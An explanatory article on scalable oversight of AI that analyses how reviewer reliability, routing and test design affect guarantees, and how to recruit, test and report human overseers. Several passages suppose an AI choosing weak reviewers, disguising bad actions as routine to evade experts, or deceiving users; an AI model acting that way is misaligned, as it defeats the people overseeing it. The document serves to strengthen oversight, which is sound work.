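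In this protocol, a person questions an AI about a fixed claim, such as "this conference schedule has no clashes." In each round, they run a check, for example by comparing the times of two randomly chosen sessions. If a check fails, they reject the claim and the review ends. Each passed check adds evidence, and they accept the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold.

Let q be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

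1 − c(1 − q).

If c and q are the same in every round, the limit for n checks is this number to the nth power.

Suppose q is 50%, and the company's weak, typical and expert reviewers perform a check correctly 60%, 90% and 98% of the time. The average is 87.8%. If the company used this average for c, it would calculate that a false claim passes one check at most 56.1% of the time and six checks at most 3.1% of the time, which is below a target of 5%. But for a weak reviewer, the limit is 70% for one check and 11.8% for six. The 5% guarantee would not hold for weak reviewers, and an AI that could choose its reviewer would choose one of them.

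The company could state its guarantee as an average over reviewers, but it would have to average their final results instead of putting their average c into the formula. With six checks, the pool's true average is 3.6%, which still meets the target. With a stricter target of 0.1%, using the average c in the formula gives 12 checks. The true average after 12 checks would be 0.2%, twice the target, and weak reviewers would account for about two-thirds of it.

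The calculation is wrong because the same person does the whole review. Each time a false claim passes a check, the probability that the reviewer is weak rises. After five passed checks, weak reviewers make up 28% of those still reviewing a false claim, up from 10% at the start.

The proof rules this out by requiring c to hold after every possible dialogue, including those in which the AI gives accurate answers but presents them in a way that makes the check harder. According to the paper, a success rate averaged over participants, rounds or tasks "is not evidence for such a bound". Testing the least capable reviewers is therefore necessary for a guarantee that covers everyone, but not sufficient, since they might do worse when tired or when a cleverer AI presents the evidence. Nobody has yet measured c for human reviewers in this protocol.

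*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has a similar requirement, but its overseers are numerical scores instead of people. Each overseer's error must stay within a limit for every situation and action, and the method adds the limits together. If nine overseers are never off by more than 0.01 and a tenth can be off by 0.20, the limits add up to 0.29, with over two-thirds of that total coming from the tenth overseer.

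A person can also have weak spots despite a low average error rate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers debates in which the debaters narrow their arguments down to questions that people then answer. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally see, but skilled debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions, mostly from that 1%.

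The post suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overwrite a small share of the human answers. The other debater can then win only with an argument that still holds with that many errors. One commenter asked how to measure the error rate on questions that have no known answers. A reply suggested comparing people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time, though this also requires knowing which questions the debaters will raise. Another commenter worried that the attacker could overwrite the few answers on which a claim depends.

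### Training, selection and routing

A company can train its weakest reviewers to the typical standard. This lowers the miss rate from 12.2% to 9.2% under random assignment, and from 40% to 10% against an AI that targets the weakest reviewers. Training the bottom tenth is therefore worth far more if the AI might be able to tell reviewers apart.

Selection works about as well, provided the company can identify the weak reviewers. Regulators do something similar when they license pilots and reactor operators. Job titles may be a poor way to identify weak reviewers. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied people using AI agents that deceived them. In two coding scenarios, IT professionals noticed the problem in 0% and 9.1% of cases, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for general users. The paper suggests that the professionals concentrated on the quality of the agent's output and assumed the agent was working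 honestly. These percentages would fit groups of only 11 professionals and 37 general users, and if so, the difference could easily be luck. But they are no reason to expect that hiring by profession would remove the weakest overseers.

Routing means sending the riskiest actions to the best reviewers. The experts in the example can handle a tenth of all reviews. If an automatic filter sends them half of the bad actions and the other reviewers get the rest, the overall miss rate falls to 7.7% without dismissing any reviewers. But an AI that learns to make its bad actions look routine could avoid the experts. Only weak and typical reviewers would then check its bad actions, and together they miss 13.3%, slightly more than under random assignment.

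Reviewers could instead escalate the cases they feel unsure about, but this catches only the errors they make with low confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured this problem in AI judges. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1 was at least 90% confident in 53% of its errors, so escalating only less confident judgments would have missed those errors. For another judge model, JEV 1.13, the figure was 21%. Human reviewers may differ, but an overconfident weak reviewer would rarely ask for help.

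Designing the whole protocol for the weakest reviewers also has drawbacks. With the numbers used for the formal guarantee, a 5% limit on accepting false claims takes five checks for an expert, six for a typical reviewer and nine for a weak one. Making everyone do nine would nearly double the experts' work. Reviewers would also reject more true claims, because each extra check is another chance to make a mistake. Even with an AI that always answers properly, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim would fall from 90% to 83% for an expert and from 53% to 39% for a typical reviewer. For a weak reviewer doing nine checks, it would be only 1%. People might do much better than these minimums in practice, but a longer review is not a good way to make up for very unreliable reviewers.

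Similarly, splitting the work into small steps may help some overseers but not others. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares five small checks of a matrix multiplication with doing the whole multiplication by hand. Under its assumptions about mental effort, the small checks meet a 5% limit on false acceptance and the single large check doesn't. If the large check is half as demanding, as it might be for someone with more expertise, it also meets the limit, so the expert doesn't need the smaller steps. Experts who find a procedure needlessly slow may also skip parts of it, as some reactor operators did.

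A company can avoid some of these drawbacks by adjusting the protocol to each reviewer. In the formal model, a passed check counts for more when a more reliable reviewer performs it, so experts can stop after fewer checks without weakening the guarantee. This requires a trustworthy measurement of each reviewer's reliability.

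## How many overseers of each kind are needed, and how should they be chosen and reported?

A company has to measure how well its reviewers do before it can train the weakest ones or adjust a protocol to each person. The examples here use the same pool as before, in which 10% of reviewers are weak and miss 40% of bad actions, 80% are typical and miss 10%, and 10% are experts and miss 2%. A real company would run the test to find these numbers.

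### Deciding whom and what to test

The company should first write down who may oversee the AI and what minimum qualification they need. It must be able to check the qualification, so "passed the company's review exam" works better than "experienced engineer", which is open to interpretation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing the population by both expertise in the subject and familiarity with AI, the two traits expected to affect results the most. Its 33 guidelines cover trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, and nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. Still, most of the advice about participants applies equally well to oversight.

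Next, the company divides its overseers into groups that might fail in different ways. Each extra group needs its own participants, so a division is worth making only if the company would act on the difference. According to the trial guidelines, comparing how much two groups benefit from a protocol takes about four times as many participants as measuring the average benefit. A company that wants to know whether a new display helps weak reviewers more than typical ones should plan for the larger sample from the start.

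The company then has to choose which claim to test, since Lau and Boring argue that a test's validity depends on the decision it will inform. It might want to show that a permission screen has no serious design flaw, that weak reviewers miss fewer than 20% of dangerous requests, or that the miss rate across the whole pool of reviewers is acceptable. Each claim requires a different number and mix of people.

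### Enough people to see a flaw

Suppose a flaw in the permission screen trips up a share p of the people in some group. If n people from that group each use the screen once, the chance that at least one of them runs into the flaw is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to each kind of reviewer. The middle column uses the FDA's minimum of 15 people per group.

| Share of the group that the flaw trips up | Chance that 15 people reveal it | People needed for a 90% chance |
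|---|---|---|
| 40% (weak reviewers) | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% (typical reviewers) | 79% | 22 |
| 2% (experts) | 26% | 114 |

Testing weak reviewers is therefore an efficient way to look for flaws, provided the company recruits them deliberately. If one in ten people in the pool is a weak reviewer, and a flaw causes 40% of weak reviewers and nobody else to make mistakes, a random sample would need 57 people for a 90% chance of revealing the flaw. A random sample of 15 might include no weak reviewers at all.

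Nobody knows p before the test, so the company has to decide how rare a flaw it is willing to overlook. If a protocol has ten flaws and the test has an independent 90% chance of revealing each, the chance of finding all ten is only 35%. Raising that chance to 90% would take nine weak reviewers instead of five, or 44 typical ones instead of 22.

There may not be 114 experts available to test. Lau and Boring describe the same difficulty in nuclear research, where studies with licensed operators on full-scale simulators can't feasibly include enough people to capture rare errors. An AI company with 12 specialist reviewers could test all of them and still have only a 22% chance of seeing a flaw that causes 2% of experts to make mistakes. Having each specialist use the screen several times helps if the flaw occasionally causes anyone to make a mistake, but not if it always affects the same few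 people and the company hasn't hired any of them yet.

### What a clean result proves

The same formula, run backwards, gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test in which nobody fails. With n people tested once each, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If no one in the test fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 18% for 15 people and about 5% for 60. If the true failure rate were above that limit, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

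When none of the n people tested fail, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate, provided n is above about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report operations without complications, and credited it to Hanley. By this rule, a company that wants to show a failure rate below 1% needs to test 300 people and see no failures.

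Most tests will include some failures, and one failure among 60 people raises the upper limit from 5% to nearly 8%. To support the claim that weak reviewers miss fewer than 20% of dangerous requests, the company needs a sample large enough to allow for some misses. If weak reviewers miss 3 of 30 requests, the upper limit is about 24%, which is too high to support the claim. If they miss 10 of 100, the observed rate is still 10%, but the upper limit is about 16%, which is low enough. Both calculations assume that each request goes to a different person.

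### Why many decisions by few people add little

Twenty weak reviewers who each judge many requests provide less information than 100 who judge the same total, though 100 are harder to find. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so someone who misses the first five faults will probably miss more of the next five than a colleague who caught the first five.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For misses, ρ is the variance of individual miss rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is now the average miss rate. It is 0 if everyone has the same miss rate and 1 if some people miss everything and the rest miss nothing. For the mixed pool, it is about 0.09.

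If each person makes m decisions, the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information is roughly

total decisions ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Suppose 20 people each review 30 faulty items, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 3.9, so their 600 decisions are as informative as about 154 independent ones. Giving each person 60 items raises that number only to 174, while recruiting 40 people to review 30 items each doubles it to 308. With 20 people, it can't exceed 200, however many items they review.

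*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for how many decisions must be collected to obtain a given amount of information. With ρ at 0.1, one person must make 9 decisions to provide as much information as 5 independent ones and 36 to provide as much as 8, and cannot provide as much as 10 however many decisions they make.

The ceiling is much lower for language models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate the same answers ten times and found correlations between the ratings of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking the same model judge again is therefore a poor substitute for asking more people.

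Ignoring the correlation is most dangerous when a test finds no misses. In a different pool, one reviewer in ten might miss 40% of faults and the others none, for an average miss rate of 4%. If the company picks 20 reviewers at random and gives each 30 faults, there is a 12% chance that it picks none of the bad ones and so sees no misses. Applying the rule of three to all 600 decisions would then give a miss rate below 0.5%.

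Researchers have long collected judgments from too few people. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined human ratings of computer-generated text. The most common design at a major conference in 2019 used three workers and 100 items, which was usually too small to detect anything but large differences. The paper recommends having more workers rate each item.

Items can also be too similar. If all the planted faults are variations on three security holes, the results provide little evidence about other faults. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) accounted for such similarity when planning how many answers its raters should check. It needed the equivalent of about 173 independent judgments, but had the raters label 480 answers because the answers concerned only ten medical questions.

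The simplest sound analysis is to calculate each person's miss rate and base the confidence interval on how much those rates vary between people. Another option is a mixed model, a regression that gives each participant their own baseline. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used one to compare forms of AI assistance for human raters. Mixed models need enough data from each person, though. They were planned for the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, but several didn't produce a reliable fit, perhaps because participants answered only four questions each. *Confirmation bias* therefore also reported simpler models, which treat four answers from one person like answers from four people.

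### Recruiting extra weak reviewers

A company that tests reviewers in proportion to their share of the workforce will learn a lot about its typical reviewers and little about its weak ones. It can include more weak reviewers in the test, as long as it then weights each group's miss rate by the share of bad actions that group will handle in practice.

Suppose the company tests 300 people on one bad action each. The table compares two ways of choosing them, with margins of error at 95% confidence.

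| People tested (weak, typical, expert) | Margin for weak reviewers | Margin for the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 240, 30 | ±17.5 points | ±3.5 points |
| 100, 100, 100 | ±9.6 points | ±4.8 points |

Equal groups nearly halve the uncertainty about weak reviewers but make the estimate for the whole pool less precise. The loss can be larger when the groups' sizes are very uneven. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated checks on a sample of a language model's answers, grouped by the model's confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when each group received the same number of checks and 2.46 when larger groups received more. A roughly proportional sample is therefore better for a claim about the whole pool, while recruiting extra weak reviewers is worthwhile for a claim about them.

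Forgetting the weights would be a serious mistake. With three equal groups, the unweighted average miss rate is 17.3%, compared with the true 12.2%.

Weighting can't correct for unrepresentative people within a group. If the only weak reviewers who volunteer are unusually keen to improve, the protocol will look too safe even when their group is weighted correctly. An employer can reduce this problem by drawing names at random from the staff list and running the test during working hours.

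### Finding out who is weak

Job titles and years of experience are poor guides to ability among qualified people, so the company needs a pretest. It should include sound items as well as faulty ones, so that no one can get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

A short pretest will still mislabel people. Suppose 100 reviewers from the mixed pool each check ten faulty changes, and the company labels everyone who misses three or more as weak. On average, it will label 14 people as weak, of whom about eight are weak and six are typical. The 14 will have missed 40% of the faults in the pretest, but they will miss only about 28% of new faults.

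Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Yu and colleagues had to remove the same effect from their results on radiologists. Here it would make a useless protocol introduced between the two tests appear to cut the miss rate by 12 points. *Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that the effect is larger when measurements contain more error and when researchers follow up only people selected by their first score.

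Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) advises using one baseline measurement to select people and another for the analysis, preferably from different days. Alternatively, the company could randomly assign half of the weak reviewers to the new protocol and half to the old one, so that luck would affect both halves equally.

A longer pretest mislabels fewer reviewers. With 30 faulty changes and a cut-off of seven misses, the company would label about 12 people as weak, ten of them correctly. Together, the 12 would miss about 35% of new faults. The company should publish this rate, because the pretest score exaggerates how bad the weakest reviewers are.

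### Inability or inattention?

During the main test, participants should have the training, tools and time they would have at work, and the testers should record how long each decision takes. Some participants will answer too fast to have read the item, but speed alone doesn't clearly show that they were careless, so it may not justify excluding them.

*Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) discusses ways of detecting guessing on educational tests. In one earlier experiment, methods based on a time limit misclassified 8.0% to 16.4% of answers. Some people guess quickly because they don't care, and others because they see that they can't answer the question. *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* cites research in which people with lower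 ability guessed rapidly more often. A filter for careless participants will therefore also remove some with low ability.

Attention checks can have the same effect. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* used two of them. Of the people who reached the first check, 4% failed it, compared with 24% of those who reached the second. The survey team confirmed that the people removed tended to be younger, male and less educated, as is usual for such checks. So a researcher who chooses a harder check may also end up with a different population.

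Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, call these unnoticed effects "shadow" biases. In one experiment they discuss, the researchers removed 6 of 19 participants, two for low accuracy and four for moving too much during brain recordings. Siritzky and colleagues also criticise their own earlier study of conscientiousness, which required people to complete long surveys, follow detailed instructions and pass attention checks. These requirements probably excluded the least conscientious people. An oversight study that measures diligence after screening for it would have the same flaw.

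A protocol's failure rate includes faults that overseers miss through inattention and faults they can't recognise. The distinction matters when the company decides what to do next, because training may help overseers who can't recognise a fault, while a shorter queue may help those who have stopped looking.

Including a few very easy faults can help testers tell inattentive reviewers from unskilled ones. A reviewer who catches the easy faults but misses the subtle ones is probably paying attention but lacks skill. One who misses both at similar rates may not be paying attention, and testers could ask that reviewer to repeat part of the test after a break. But researchers have good reason to exclude a reviewer who secretly asked a chatbot for the answers, if real overseers won't have access to one.

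### Cost

Pretests are cheap compared with long experiments. At the $16 an hour that Rahman and colleagues paid for their survey, a half-hour pretest of 100 people would cost $800. Suppose the main test costs $840 per person, which is about what most freelancers earned in the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*. Testing the 12 people labelled as weak would bring the total to roughly $11,000, and adding 22 typical reviewers would raise it to about $29,000. The company would have to put about 100 randomly recruited people through the main test to get ten weak reviewers, which would cost $84,000.

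A half-hour pretest may be too short for 30 faulty changes if each takes several minutes to read, but the saving would still be large if the pretest cost five times as much.

The main drawback of testing specialists is that it takes them away from other work. Reviewing 30 faulty changes and 30 sound ones at ten minutes each takes ten hours, so testing 12 specialists takes 120 hours. A company that can't spare them for that long could still run a shorter test to look for flaws, but it shouldn't claim to know the specialists' miss rates.

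### Treating weak participants fairly

People recruited for low ability should earn the same as everyone else for the same time. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which compared language models with high-school students, PhD students and engineers, offered $70 for a test that could take up to five hours, but only to participants whose work passed its quality checks. This rule discourages careless work, but in a study of weak overseers it could deny pay to the people the researchers need, even when they make an honest effort. Researchers can avoid this by paying for time and adding a small bonus for accuracy.

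*Human participants in AI research* (2023) asks researchers to report whether they told participants the purpose of the study. Telling participants they were chosen for their low scores could embarrass them and change their behavior. When seeking consent, researchers can truthfully say that the study needs people with a wide range of scores, and after the study they can explain how they chose participants.

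Employees have more at stake than online participants, because they could be fired over a bad result. If they expect this, both the best and the worst of them will be more careful during the test than they are at work. But an employer can't responsibly ignore learning that one of its reviewers misses 40% of dangerous actions. One compromise is to announce in advance that results may lead to training or a different assignment, but not to dismissal or lower pay. The company can publish individual results under code numbers. In a group of three or four experts, it should also leave out details such as job title, since colleagues could use them to identify people.

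### What to report

AI researchers often report very little about the people they test. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline. Of those, only one gave the time limit and only one other gave the screen resolution.

Related kinds of research have better reporting standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and any feature of recruitment likely to bias the sample. The trial guidelines also call for the number of people excluded and why, the results with and without them, and a diagram of how many people remained at each stage.

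A report can easily omit how many participants were excluded. *Confirmation bias* replaced participants who were too fast or failed comprehension questions until it had 192, so the final sample size doesn't show how many it excluded.

Combining people's answers can also hide how individuals perform. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. They report that majority votes were right 49.9% of the time and individuals 43.5%. A company that plans to have one person review each action needs the individual figure.

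A paper that tests an oversight protocol on people should report:

- whom the protocol is for, the minimum qualification, and the share of the work each group will do;
- the claim under test, and how the researchers chose the number of people;
- where they recruited participants, how many they invited and what they paid;
- everyone they screened out, excluded or replaced, and everyone who dropped out, with the stage, the reason and any results;
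- the training, the delay before the test, the time limit, the tools and the version of the AI;
- how many good and bad items each person reviewed, and how the researchers knew which were which;
- each person's misses, false alarms and undecided cases, with their group and pretest score where privacy allows;
- the error rates for each group and for the weighted pool, with confidence intervals that allow for several decisions by the same person.
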